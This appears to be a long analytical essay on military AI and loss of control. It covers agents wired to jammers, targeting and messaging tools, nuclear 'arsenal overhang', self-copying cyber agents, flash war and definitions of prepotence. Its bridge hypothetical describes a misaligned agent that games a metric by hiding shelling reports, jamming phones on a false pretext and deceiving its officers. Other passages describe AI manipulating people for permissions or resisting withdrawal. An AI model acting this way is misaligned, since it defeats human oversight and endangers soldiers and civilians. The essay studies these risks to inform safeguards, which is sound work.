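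*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, warns of this kind of failure. Agents based on language models can accumulate errors over long sequences of actions, so the proposal recommends checks at intermediate steps and limits on how long an agent works unsupervised. The design is conceptual and untested, but a check on whether the family had received the warning would have stopped the errors from accumulating at the farm.

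**The operator is malicious.** An officer wants to drive a minority out of one of the villages. He tells the agent that saboteurs are hiding there and asks it to clear the village. The message system sends false warnings of shelling, the jammer blocks phone service so nobody can check them, and the targeting software lists the cars that have not left. This is misuse, since the harm serves the officer's objective. If the agent could only recommend actions, he would still need other officers' approval, unless he was the one approving. If it could act, he could do alone what might once have needed staff from three units, any of whom could have refused or reported him. The agent might refuse, but the officer controls much of the information it receives.

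The agent is misaligned. In training, it scored points for every hour in which the brigade's log recorded no attack on the bridge, and it now tries to keep attacks out of the log. Most entries come from volunteers along the river, who phone in when they see shelling.

If the agent can read incoming reports, it can learn when the volunteers call and leave their reports out of its summaries. If it can make recommendations, it can propose jamming the mobile network at those hours, citing enemy drones as the reason, and moving the brigade's own drone to a quieter stretch of the river. It can also draft a text asking villagers to keep the lines free. An officer could reasonably approve all three. If the agent can act on its own, it needs no approval and doesn't have to give a reason.

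The shelling continues, the log shows no problems, and supply trucks drive onto a damaged bridge. The jammer transmitted on the requested frequencies, the targeting software labelled every vehicle correctly, and the villagers did what the text asked, so testing the tools would have found no fault. This is a loss of control in the broad sense because the agent deceived the people responsible for it. If someone drives to the bridge, sees the craters and disconnects the agent, it is a Deviation, the mildest degree. It becomes more serious if the brigade can no longer coordinate its defences without the agent, or if the agent has made itself hard to disconnect.

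A mistaken agent and a misaligned one can look alike for a while. According to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, an unreliable system may correct its mistakes, whereas a misaligned one may persistently pursue the wrong objective and counteract attempts at correction. At the farm, an aligned agent would have cancelled the strike if the family had called, but the misaligned agent at the bridge would try to prevent any such call.

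### Information, power and autonomy

Kempkey and colleagues suggest that access of this kind could raise the risk of loss of control by making a misaligned system more dangerous in three ways. More information, such as military data and internal communications, lets the system better understand its surroundings and its own situation. More power, such as the ability to issue commands, lets it pursue its objective more effectively. More autonomy lets it act without approval, so signs of misalignment may go unnoticed and the harmful behaviour may continue.

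The bridge example involves all three factors. Narrow tools provide information (the list of active phones) and power (the jammer). People provide autonomy when the brigade stops requiring an officer's approval.

Kempkey and colleagues make this point as part of an argument about wars outside the great powers. They argue that war makes leaders feel more threatened, so leaders value speed and scale more and give AI systems riskier access. The case is strongest in a fragile state after years of fighting. They say the links from war to threat and from threat to access both need empirical study. The composition argument concerns what happens once an agent has the access, so it does not depend on either link and applies just as well to a great power at peace.

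They also give reasons to doubt the pathway. Approval requirements, transparency and other rules may still let people override a misaligned system or audit its decisions, so greater access need not mean greater risk. AI could also strengthen institutions by improving records and coordination and reducing corruption, though they consider this even more speculative. The argument about approval is stronger, but it depends on where the approving officer gets his information. At the bridge, an officer's approval of the jamming didn't help because the agent had supplied the reason for it.

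They judge the affordances pathway "plausible but context-dependent" overall, although it belongs to the hypothesis they call their most speculative. The pathway also assumes that weaker states and armed groups will obtain AI systems capable enough to pose the danger. The three mechanisms are therefore best used as a checklist when an army connects an agent to its systems, not as evidence that harm is likely.

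### Arsenal overhang

In discussions of AI, an overhang is an existing resource that a new system could suddenly put to use. Maas has used the term "arsenal overhang" for cases where that resource is military and nuclear infrastructure. He and his co-authors cut the argument from their chapter on military AI for length and focus.

A misaligned AI would need some means of causing a catastrophe. If it had to invent and build a weapon, it would need laboratories, factories, materials and time, and people might notice at any stage. But states already keep nuclear weapons ready to launch, along with warning systems and command networks that turn a decision into an attack within minutes. The AI would only have to get those weapons used, which may take much less ability than building them.

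*Nuclear arms reduction to lower AI risk*, a short proposal on an online forum, argues that a powerful AI acting against humans could manipulate or use launch-ready nuclear systems, and that the problem needs more research. One reader agreed, reasoning that only a handful of weapons threaten all eight billion people, so it makes sense to secure those before worrying about weapons nobody has imagined.

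An AI could get the weapons used by breaking into the systems that transmit orders, deceiving the people who give them, or provoking a war in which leaders launch for their own reasons. The last two require no access to the weapons. Deception may be easiest when leaders have little time. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that decision times may shrink to minutes under launch-on-warning, a policy of firing as soon as sensors detect incoming missiles.

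Narrow AI systems matter to this argument because they let software use more of an arsenal. An AI agent may be able to direct a drone that accepts coordinates from a computer, but it can do nothing with a shell in a bunker. Anduril, an American defence company, says its Lattice platform integrates "thousands of sensors and effectors" (effectors are devices that act on the world, including weapons). Davidovic, who uses Lattice as her main example, finds no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. But connecting an agent to a platform like this would give the agent access to everything the platform controls.

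The argument implies that tool access increases loss-of-control risk, but not by how much, which depends on what a capable agent could do without any military tools. If an AI could fake or transmit launch orders, persuading leaders never to use nuclear weapons would do little to reduce the risk, but keeping fewer weapons ready to launch would help. Such an AI could probably also look for other routes to catastrophe, such as engineered disease. Smaller arsenals would close only one route, so people who accept the argument still have reason to spend most of their effort on the AI itself.

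### Whether the danger belongs to the agent

A defender of the separate-risks position can accept all this and still argue that the danger comes from the agent. The jammer at the bridge worked correctly, and under an aligned agent it would have helped the brigade. On this view, misalignment research should study agents, not jammers.

The wrong objective did come from the agent. Improving the jammer's goals would not have helped, because it had none that mattered. But the amount of harm depends on both the agent and the jammer. Stix and colleagues call society vulnerable once advanced AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control, so that only a trigger is missing. Connecting tools to an agent adds to this vulnerability before anything has gone wrong, even if the agent's developers have made no mistake.

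One can test how much a tool matters by imagining the same agent without it. The jammer added little if the agent could have hidden the shelling just as well through its summaries, but it was part of the cause if the agent needed it to stop the volunteers' calls. The answer will differ from tool to tool, and it may change as agents learn to do without tools what they now need them for.

Misalignment can also reverse the usual safety benefit of better engineering, which the objection does not account for. In 1991, a timing error in the software of an American Patriot missile battery caused it to miss an incoming missile, which killed 28 soldiers. A more accurate Patriot would have been safer. CNAS points out that greater capability can make a misaligned system more dangerous, since a targeting system that has learned the wrong targets becomes better at finding them. The same applies to the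 tools an agent uses, so a lead in narrow systems such as target detectors can reduce accidents while the agent is aligned but increase the harm it can do if it is misaligned.

### Authorisation outside the agent

Armies can also withhold the power to authorise an action from the agent, for example by requiring an officer's code for every strike. The strictest controls are on nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association cites US doctrine defining nuclear command as the President's exercise of authority through established command lines. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. It also argues that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined than elected ones to hand such decisions to anyone or anything else.

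Requiring human approval can stop a misaligned agent from firing on its own, as long as the agent cannot tamper with the approval process. It is probably the best protection available for weapon release, because releases are separate events and an officer can usually look at the target. It suits jamming and influence systems less well, because jamming may have to change faster than a person can approve it, and there may be too many messages to read.

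Even where the check works, the person making it needs information about the situation. Davidovic argues that agents used to combine battlefield data also interpret it and choose what to look for next, so they settle most of what a commander's decision depends on before the commander makes it. She concludes that human judgement becomes ineffectual in those parts of the kill chain, and that armies cannot justifiably use such agents there under foreseeable conditions. An essay from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, makes the milder point that command increasingly depends on AI to perceive events and frame the options, while humans remain accountable for the result.

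Davidovic's conclusion does not hold in every case. An officer who can watch the original video or phone the volunteers himself can still exercise judgement. Her argument applies fully when information reaches him only through the agent. So outside authorisation also needs an outside source of information, but armies adopt these agents partly because people cannot keep up with the sources.

The check can also weaken over time. Stix and colleagues warn that future AI systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances and permissions. Commanders may also loosen the limits without being manipulated. CNAS notes that planning systems generally lack the authority to carry out decisions, but that pressure to relax such limits grows as the systems improve, because a planner is more useful when it connects to command systems. Defense One (2026) reported that in January 2026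 the Pentagon adopted a strategy that includes a project for agentic AI "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". It is unclear from that phrase which steps will still need a person's approval.

CNAS recommends that agencies assume the model is working against its operators, give a team of people the access the model would have, and ask them to find ways of doing harm that the safeguards miss. For the brigade, the team would try to keep the log clean for three days without any officer noticing. If they succeeded, the approval step would need redesigning, whether or not the agent was misaligned.

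### Weapons that are off the network

Some weapons have no connection that an agent could use, such as rifles and the many guns that crews load and aim by hand. Armies can also isolate the most dangerous systems. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that even an AI far more capable than humans would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, partly because states can thoroughly air-gap nuclear command systems (physically separate them from outside networks).

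That argument is about an AI trying to disable a rival's weapons, but an air gap also makes them harder to launch remotely. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could hack a missile silo from the internet. But people carry intelligence reports across air gaps every day, and they could carry a false one. An AI could also provoke a crisis without any access to nuclear systems. An agent with an ordinary jammer near a tense border might start one, and people would make every later decision themselves.

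Saying that launch systems "can be air-gapped" does not establish that states have air-gapped them. Equipment that delivers intelligence or transports warheads may be connected to networks even if the launch system is not.

The objection is weakest for the three kinds of narrow system considered here. An influence system has to reach the public, usually through ordinary phones and websites. Targeting software needs a constant supply of images and signals, and a drone that receives targets from it needs a data link. The Pentagon is also paying for more connections. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. Davidovic thinks agents based on language models are the obvious way to build it. Even a crew that fires by hand needs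 coordinates, and if those come from a list written by an agent, the gun is only partly isolated from the network.

### What a tool's narrowness limits

A tool's narrowness limits what one call can do. An agent's call to a jammer can only make it transmit, so the worst single call is a transmission on the worst frequency at the worst time. Engineers can list such calls, test many of them, and block the dangerous ones in the equipment itself, but they have no comparable list of what the agent might do.

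Making the tools narrow does not limit how many calls the agent makes, in what order, or for what purpose. Suppose each of the brigade's three tools accepts ten commands. Engineers could test all thirty in a day, but there are 27,000 possible sequences of three commands and about 590 trillion of ten. Most sequences would be pointless or harmless, and nobody needs to test them all. Still, the harm at the bridge came from combining the jamming, the drone's new route and the text to the villagers, each of which the brigade had allowed.

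The limit is also stricter for some tools than for others. A jammer can affect only equipment that receives its signals, whoever is controlling it. Targeting software can recognise only what it was trained to recognise, though an agent can use its output for purposes the designers never considered. A message-writing system has the loosest limit, because its readers can do anything people can do. An agent with no connection to the power grid might still get a generator switched off by sending the generator's operator a convincing text.

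## The case that systems without general agency can escape control themselves

The brigade at the bridge lost control because a general agent was running its tools. Some researchers think people could also lose control of narrow military systems without any general agent. People have failed to stop epidemics and invasive insects, which make no plans, because they spread faster than anyone could respond. On this view, people lose control of a system when they can't keep up with its effects, and that could happen even if the system works in only one domain.

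### A definition that leaves generality out

The most exact concept for this view comes from Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They call an AI technology prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

1. The transformation is at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
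2. No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse it, even if all of them suddenly agreed that they should. Pushing the change in a different direction does not count as stopping it.

Neither condition mentions intelligence, goals or plans. Critch and Krueger left these out on purpose. Earlier arguments often began with superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom argued that humanity probably could not stop such a system. Critch and Krueger thought his arguments assumed something close to a rational agent, and they did not want their concept to depend on that. They looked instead for smaller sets of abilities that might be enough, which they called "minimum viable existential risks". They give three examples:

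- **Technological autonomy** is the ability to outperform all the world's scientists and engineers at new research.
- **Replication speed** is the ability to make copies and use up resources too quickly for people to intervene.
- **Social acumen** is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually.

The first ability is extremely general, so the case that narrow systems can escape control depends on the other two. Critch and Krueger illustrate replication with viruses. A virus can kill a large animal as a side effect of copying itself, without being more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense. It only has to get past the immune system, which Critch and Krueger call "a domain-specific problem".

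A virus can kill an animal far more complex than itself, but it seldom wipes out the species, because some animals resist it and others are never exposed to it. Humanity is more like the species than the animal, so a replicating system would have to reach nearly everyone, or something nearly everyone depends on, to meet the second condition.

Critch and Krueger also use "misaligned" in an unusual sense. They call a prepotent system misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment. They expect most unstoppable changes to the planet to be fatal in the end, because people need oxygen, liquid water, food and a fairly narrow range of temperatures. Their definition concerns only the outcome, so even a system with no objective could be misaligned.

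### Whether a narrow military system could be prepotent

Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that AI systems at the time were too limited to threaten humanity's existence. Targeting software still falls far short of their definition because it only produces a list of targets, and so do jammers, because their crews can always cut the power.

An influence system comes closest, because social acumen is one of the three abilities. Persuasion alone can contribute to enormous harm. Critch and Krueger observe that one man's speeches and writings, at a time of unrest, did much to bring about the Holocaust.

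However, the second condition is hard for a persuasive system to meet. Its power comes from misleading or dividing people, but the definition depends on what people could do if they all suddenly agreed, and in that case they could switch off the servers. The system would be prepotent only if it had already persuaded people to give up something they could not take back, such as command of an automated army. A system that could do this over months or years, against opposition, would probably have the planning ability that narrow systems lack.

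The definition is more permissive about what counts as one system. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate, so two hostile armies' targeting networks together count as one. Under their definition, a system can also become prepotent after deployment. If the two networks could launch nuclear weapons, the pair might become prepotent once enough missiles were in the air, since nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

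But most of the destructive power in that case comes from the warheads. Even the Soviet Perimeter system, which had no modern AI, might count as prepotent on this reading. So none of the three kinds of narrow system is likely to be prepotent by itself, but a simple automatic trigger attached to a large enough arsenal could be.

### Cyber agents that nobody can recall

Armed forces also attack computers, and there replication is a practical possibility. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that researchers have overlooked the danger of software that would plan and carry out such attacks for a state without any person directing it. They think AI safety researchers have been vague about how a loss of control would cause damage and have tied it too closely to superintelligence, while military ethicists have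 mostly worried about armed robots.

Dubber and Lazar compare a rogue drone to an industrial accident, because it soon needs fuel, ammunition and repairs. Software, they argue, needs no such supplies and can copy itself. Once copies are running on networks in many countries, disconnecting one computer or one country does not remove them all. Defenders would have to find every copy, and might never know whether they had found the last one.

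They also argue that states have reasons to build such agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these services can coerce an enemy. A small state might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its government or cut it off from the internet, since this would be a cheaper deterrent than nuclear weapons. If each state fears that its rivals will deploy such agents first, it may deploy its own before testing it properly.

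A rogue agent would then persist, staying mostly quiet but occasionally attacking infrastructure. Dubber and Lazar suggest that removing it could mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications. They call this a credible path to catastrophe but do not estimate its probability.

They answer three objections:

- Some people expect autonomous agents to be too fragile to work unsupervised, especially against an enemy who feeds them false information. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, because network traffic comes in standard formats with labels. They also point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs that did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 although neither could adapt to its surroundings.
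- Others expect defenders to notice such a large program copying itself. Dubber and Lazar reply that intruders have often moved very large amounts of data without being noticed in time, and that defences vary greatly between organisations and countries.
- A third group would rely on an international ban. Dubber and Lazar think states could not verify one, since a state that discloses its cyber weapons makes them useless, and they point out that stolen code spreads far more easily than uranium.

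The two 2017 programs only partly support the first reply. They are good evidence that simple software can spread around the world and do great damage. But the world's networks survived them, so they are weaker evidence that software can remain beyond human control. That would depend on the software being able to adapt, which neither program could do. Dubber and Lazar partly concede this. They found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and they described reliable autonomous planning as technically possible but not yet achieved.

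Their proposals suit a danger that people may fail to prevent. They want states to avoid leaking such software or lending it to proxy groups, to develop better ways to detect and disable it, and to ensure that staff can still run power and water systems by hand. Manual operation would help whether the attacker was a rogue agent, a hostile state or a criminal.

### Whether cyber agents are narrow

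Dubber and Lazar claim that the danger does not require superintelligence. This is a weaker claim than saying it does not require generality. They imagine an agent with several specialised parts and a planning part that directs them towards a goal. In their example, a state orders the agent to disrupt an election. The agent reads the electoral commission's internal documents, follows the news, and works out when an attack would leave officials the least time to recover.

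This agent's assignment is narrow, covering only cyber operations, but its abilities are much broader. It reads and writes ordinary language, deceives people and plans around an institution's calendar. It might well have two of the three abilities that a takeover requires, since it finds another route when defenders block one and takes account of what they can see. It lacks the third, planning across domains, only if attacking computers counts as one domain. Nearly every bank, hospital and army now depends on computers, so attacking them can affect most other domains.

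It therefore falls between a narrow system and a general agent. It differs from the planning agent at the bridge mainly in having its tools built in. People who think only general agents can escape control could accept Dubber and Lazar's whole argument and simply count the cyber agent as general. (How well current agents do in cyber evaluations and incidents is a separate question.)

One can imagine a narrower program that spreads and adapts to each network's defences but cannot read documents or choose targets by their political effect. This would be much closer to the virus. It would be less dangerous in some ways, because it could not plan around a government's response, but more dangerous in others, because nobody could persuade it to stop or give it new orders.

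For a cyber agent, the answer to the "whose objective" question depends on what caused the copying. If a state built an agent to spread and used it to shut down an enemy's power stations, the damage is misuse. If the copies then spread to neutral countries because of a programming error, that spread is an accident, though the state cannot end it. Dubber and Lazar also consider that an agent might come to copy itself because copies help it complete its mission. If it kept spreading after its operators tried to withdraw it, that would be a loss of control driven by misalignment.

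### Flash war

Systems can escape human control through speed as well as replication, and speed requires no copying or planning. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, warns of "flash war", in which fighting between automated systems escalates too fast for people to control.

The name comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, leading US share indices fell abruptly, erasing almost $1 trillion of market value, and rebounded, all within half an hour. As *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recounts, investigators at the US Securities and Exchange Commission traced the fall to one very large order and the selling by high-speed trading programs that followed it. Each program reacted to price movements that the others had helped to cause. None had the goal of crashing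 the market, and they did not need to be AI.

A military version might begin at a disputed border. A patrol drone loses its navigation signal and drifts a kilometre over the line, where the other state's air defences shoot it down. The first state has programmed its forces to strike any battery that fires on them, and they do. The second has programmed its forces to attack every launcher in range if it loses a battery. Officials in each state approved their own rule in peacetime, and both rules probably seemed sensible. The two states are at war before anyone works out that the first drone had strayed by accident.

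*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which governments guard their borders with millions of drones, and leaders write stricter rules into the drones' software to show toughness in negotiations. One violation triggers a response that crosses a deeper boundary, which triggers another response, until a world war kills almost everyone. The escalation is believable, but a death toll that high is much less so unless the drones carry far deadlier weapons or provoke their use.

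Systems may escape control without being fully autonomous. Three US officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), wrote a fictional history in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange after a flash war, though neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre said armies might accept the danger because they fear being outpaced. If one side's machines decide faster, even if they decide badly, the other side may feel forced to match their speed. Machines already control fighting in one small area, air and missile defence. He thinks that area will grow, and he expects the change to take several decades.

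The stock-market comparison fails mainly because no authority can halt both armies in a war. Exchanges now have circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too sharply, and these work because one authority can halt everyone at once. An army that pauses alone may be destroyed. Scharre made this point in an earlier *Foreign Policy* article, which CNAS (2018) excerpted. Prices can also recover. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) contrasts the quick rebound of 2010 with the harm of a flash war, which could be catastrophic.

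This is a problem for Gruetzemacher's advice to set automatic cut-offs in advance. Each army can install a cut-off on its own systems but will be reluctant to let it work during an attack. Rivals would have to agree in peacetime on what stops both sides' systems, and then trust each other to leave it in place.

Physical limits make flash war less likely in some kinds of fighting. A drone may need half an hour to reach its target, and deciding faster does not shorten the flight. Software speeds up a war most where human decisions were the slowest step, as in jamming, cyberattacks and short-range defence. An exchange of long-range missiles leaves people at least a few minutes to decide.

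*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that faster machines may leave less time for the sustained thinking that keeps countries from using nuclear weapons, but it also says that autonomous systems could buy time and make military communications harder to disrupt. Scharre accepts that AI could give leaders earlier and more reliable warning of an attack, but he worries that machines may be worse than people at controlling escalation. A soldier given a vague order to defend himself without starting a war will usually interpret it sensibly.

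Scharre's best example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computer reported five incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov knew the warning system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, so he correctly reported a malfunction. Under a fixed rule of responding to every alarm, neither consideration would have mattered. Scharre's proposals, as summarised by his interviewer, Rodriguez, include checking each alarm against a second system with entirely separate software and data.

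### Escalation, loss of control, or both

Under the "whose objective" test, a flash war counts as escalation because no system pursues an objective of its own. Each system fires under its own side's rules, even though the resulting war benefits neither side. Specialists in security studies also tend to treat flash war as escalation. In *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a talk published by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the political scientist treats battlefield autonomy as a use of narrow AI and examines how it affects arms races and deterrence.

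Escalation is also a loss of control in the broad sense if the people responsible cannot override their systems in time. Both terms can apply because escalation describes how the harm came about, while loss of control describes the commanders' inability to stop it.

The commanders' ability to override their systems may change during the fighting. In the first seconds, nobody understands what is happening, so nobody can stop it. An hour later, both commanders may understand the situation and have a working off switch, but neither uses it because his forces would be defenceless if the other side kept firing. The system is not prepotent at that point under Critch and Krueger's second condition, because both sides could stop it if they suddenly agreed to. By then the commanders lack a way to trust each other, which is an old problem in war, so they have lost control of the machines only in the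 first stage.

### War as a failure of humanity's control loop

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, would count both stages as loss of control. They point out that most writers on the subject never define control, and usually mean control over an AI system. They define control as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals". By this definition, people lose control when they can no longer set such goals or reliably achieve them, whether or not any machine has failed to follow instructions.

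On their account, anyone in control needs four things:

1. They can set goals, and change them when circumstances change.
2. They have a working control loop, which senses what is happening, decides what to do and then does it, over and over.
3. They have enough capacity to deal with whatever the world throws at them. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard fails here.
4. The people and systems working for them pursue goals that fit with their own.

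Chin and colleagues apply this to individuals, to organisations and to humanity as a whole. Humanity has no central decision-maker, but they think it sometimes behaves as if it had a control loop. For example, scientists detected that the ozone layer was thinning, governments decided to ban the chemicals responsible, and the ban allowed the layer to begin recovering.

Their example of the loop going wrong is war, in which humanity acts against its own betterment. They say there is no evidence yet that AI has pushed humanity towards conflict, but they cite reports of autonomous weapons in Libya and Ukraine, which would put AI into the last part of the loop, where decisions become actions. They argue that earlier weapons changed what armies could do, whereas AI also affects what armies decide to do and how. They urge extreme caution about letting AI into the loop merely because a rival might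 be doing so.

In a flash war, human control would fail at several points. Sensors would detect an attack but not that it began with a lost drone, and the rules would produce a decision before anyone could reconsider the goal. People would also be unable to respond fast enough.

Chin and colleagues also make the best case for including influence systems, using a civilian example. In a 2023 field experiment on about 5,000 users of the social network X, switching on the algorithmically ranked feed moved people's political attitudes, in that instance towards conservative positions. The shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. A ranking program is about as narrow as AI gets, yet it changed what people wanted, which is the first of the four requirements. The experiment involved one platform and did not study war or a deliberate military campaign, but it shows that a system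 can affect people's goals without the planning ability that a takeover would require.

If war shows that the loop has failed, as Chin and colleagues suggest, then humanity was hardly in control before AI arrived, because it has gone to war throughout recorded history. They could answer that control comes in degrees and that AI might reduce it further. That seems fair, but the claim about AI then depends on how much AI reduces control, which their framework does not measure.

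### How far the term should stretch

A defender of the separate-risks position would reply that these cases stretch "loss of control" to cover every technology that people have failed to manage. Chin and colleagues come close to agreeing. They write that the potential for loss of control, as they define it, has "existed for a long time", and their examples include a lorry driver who has a heart attack. Even a war of conquest that goes exactly as a dictator planned is a failure of humanity's control loop, although it is plainly misuse. The amount of damage alone doesn't distinguish loss of control from other failures to manage technology. WannaCry and NotPetya involved no AI, yet they did about ten times the damage that Stix and colleagues use to separate a Deviation from the higher degrees in their scheme.

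The objection is stronger against some versions of the view than others. The definition of prepotence covers many kinds of system but sets extremely strict requirements for the size and permanence of their effects, so it excludes the lorry driver, the 2017 programs and the flash crash. Dubber and Lazar's agents would have to persist against determined attempts to remove them, and most runaway technologies do not. Chin and colleagues' definition is broad on both the kind of system and its effects, so the objection is strongest against it.

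A wider definition of loss of control has practical uses. It draws attention to harm that arises when every system works as designed, which testing each system for misalignment would miss. It also brings in remedies that don't depend on an AI's goals, such as cut-offs that rivals agree on and power stations that staff can run by hand. Planners don't have to settle whether a cyber agent is narrow or general before preparing for one.

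Counting both kinds of failure under one heading would mainly obscure the difference between a system that resists people and one that acts too fast for them to intervene. Alignment research may help with a cyber agent that keeps spreading after its operators try to withdraw it, but not with two air-defence networks following their orders. Grouping the two would also make the evidence hard to interpret, since a long record of flash crashes is almost no evidence of whether an AI will one day deceive its overseers.

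Using the wider term can also shift blame. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that automated warfare could make military leaders less accountable. A general who approved a reckless rule for his drones could try to avoid responsibility by saying that humanity had lost control of AI.

Chin and colleagues' partial remedy is to specify who has lost control and at what level. In a flash war, two governments lose control of how far the fighting spreads, even though their weapons follow the rules. Saying whether the case is adversarial or accidental, as Gruetzemacher does, would also help, because a cut-off that stops two air-defence networks might not stop a cyber agent.

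## Does a lead in narrow systems bring general agents into military use?

Even if only a general agent could outmanoeuvre its overseers, narrow systems would still matter if success with them led armies to adopt general agents sooner or more carelessly. Whether this happens depends more on commanders, budgets and fear of rivals than on the narrow systems. The United States provides a partial test, because it has spent 2026 putting general-purpose AI into its armed forces, for much of that time during a war.

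### How faster targeting could create a demand for agents

The indirect argument has four steps:

1. An army acquires software that finds targets much faster than its staff can.
2. Its rivals start losing guns and vehicles sooner, so they acquire similar software, and the fighting speeds up for everyone.
3. Officers on each side can no longer read everything their software produces. They want something that can combine detections, intercepted calls, weather and ammunition stocks, and propose what to do next. A general agent can handle such varied material, but a target detector cannot.
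4. Each side connects an agent to its systems before it has good evidence that the agent is trustworthy, because waiting seems more dangerous.

Some invented numbers illustrate the pressure on the officers. Ten people who each check targets for eight hours a day have 4,800 minutes between them. With 50 candidates a day, they can spend about an hour and a half on each. If new software finds 2,000 a day, they have less than two and a half minutes for each.

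But an army whose officers are overworked has options other than a general agent. It can train more officers, raise the confidence threshold so that fewer candidates reach them, or buy another narrow program that removes duplicates. The step from overworked officers to a general agent is therefore the weakest in the argument.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors made an early version of the case in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* in 2023. They treated autonomous weapons as a step toward more dangerous uses of AI. Once an army lets software make some combat decisions, letting it make a few more looks like a small change, and a rival's progress gives the army a reason to do so. Leaders who expect to lose a war may also prefer some risk of a catastrophe for everyone to a likely defeat. Armies had barely begun to use large language models at the time,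 so this was a forecast based on how rivals tend to behave.

Kempkey and colleagues (2026) examine the deployment step in more detail, in which armies connect AI to critical and widely linked systems such as command, logistics and intelligence. Aligning an AI system well takes time and money, and war makes delay more dangerous, so they expect some armies to accept weaker alignment. They think narrow systems for surveillance, targeting and logistics have already persuaded leaders that AI changes the balance of power, and that leaders who also expect an early advantage to grow will rush to deploy the next system. This is a plausible account of how leaders think, but Kempkey and colleagues did not survey leaders or count deployments.

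The same leaders may also find it harder to notice failures. Early choices become part of the infrastructure and are hard to reverse, while the failures they cause may not appear for years. Some failures arise only when two AI models interact, so inspecting either model alone would not reveal them. Kempkey and colleagues add that outsiders get little reliable information from a war zone. People who notice a failure may be unable to tell whether a rogue AI caused it, and there may be nobody with both the authority and the safe access to shut the system down.

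All this depends on assumptions that they state. Leaders must fear defeat more than misalignment, and making a system safe must delay it or reduce its performance. If an aligned system worked just as well and arrived just as soon, nobody would gain by neglecting safety. They also concede that satellite images and other public sources may make wars easier to observe, and that isolating a system from others avoids the interaction problem. They are unsure whether wars that don't involve great powers cause any more haste than ordinary competition over AI would.

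### Jamming and autonomy

Jamming gives armies a separate reason to let machines act alone. In Ukraine, pilots steer most small attack drones remotely, using video from the drone. Both the video and the commands usually travel by radio. The radio link is weakest near the target, where the drone drops behind hills and buildings and where vehicles may carry their own jammers, so the pilot can lose the video in the last few hundred metres.

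Engineers on both sides have tried to counter jamming by changing radio frequencies often and by building drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and commands without radio. Software on some drones lets the pilot select a vehicle on the screen, then steers the drone into it without further signals. Jammers also disrupt satellite navigation, so some drones find their way by comparing the ground below them with stored images.

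The war in Ukraine is good evidence that jamming favours onboard autonomy, although controlling drones through fibre-optic cable also gets around jamming. It is much weaker evidence that jamming favours more general systems. Software that follows a selected vehicle does one task, and doing it without a pilot does not make the software more general.

Jamming may even keep general agents away from the front. A cheap drone can carry a computer that runs an image detector, but the most capable language models run in data centres, and jamming can cut the drone's link to them. Headquarters have cables and electricity, so this barrier hardly exists there.

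Smaller models could also make general agents easier to use at the front. According to The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, the American company EdgeRunner AI makes military language models that run without an internet connection and has won a contract to develop AI agents for the US Space Force.

Long missions would also make general agents more useful. Suppose an unmanned boat sails for three days, out of contact with its operators, to attack a particular warship and finds the port empty. Narrow software could turn the boat around, while a general agent might work out from radio traffic and the weather where the ship had gone. Some commanders would want an agent that could do this, and others would consider that ability the best reason to keep agents off the boat.

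Jamming removes one safeguard whatever software a drone runs, because nobody can recall a drone that has lost its link. This lasts minutes for a small drone, until it hits something or its battery runs out, but would last days for the boat.

### Reasons for armies to stay with narrow systems

The opposite argument is that good narrow systems make general agents less necessary. Targeting software can improve by finding more possible targets, which adds to the staff's work, or by making fewer mistakes, which reduces it. In the example above, 2,000 uncertain candidates overwhelm ten officers, but more accurate software that sent them 60 real targets would leave them 80 minutes for each. An army that trusts its narrow tools might see little to gain from an agent that nobody can test as thoroughly.

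Accuracy also matters for the law and for civilians. The Western Journal reports that in 2021 Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, cited an analysis of civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan. About half of the casualties it examined resulted from misidentified targets. Better target recognition, a narrow task, could prevent many such casualties.

Commanders also have reason to prefer weapons that behave predictably, since an error in battle can kill their own soldiers and end their careers. Kempkey and colleagues raise this objection to their own argument and allow that war may make leaders more cautious about unfamiliar systems. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told the Daily Caller News Foundation in an interview reported by The Western Journal that task-specific systems with limited autonomy and no outside connection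 are preferable to general-purpose AI on the internet.

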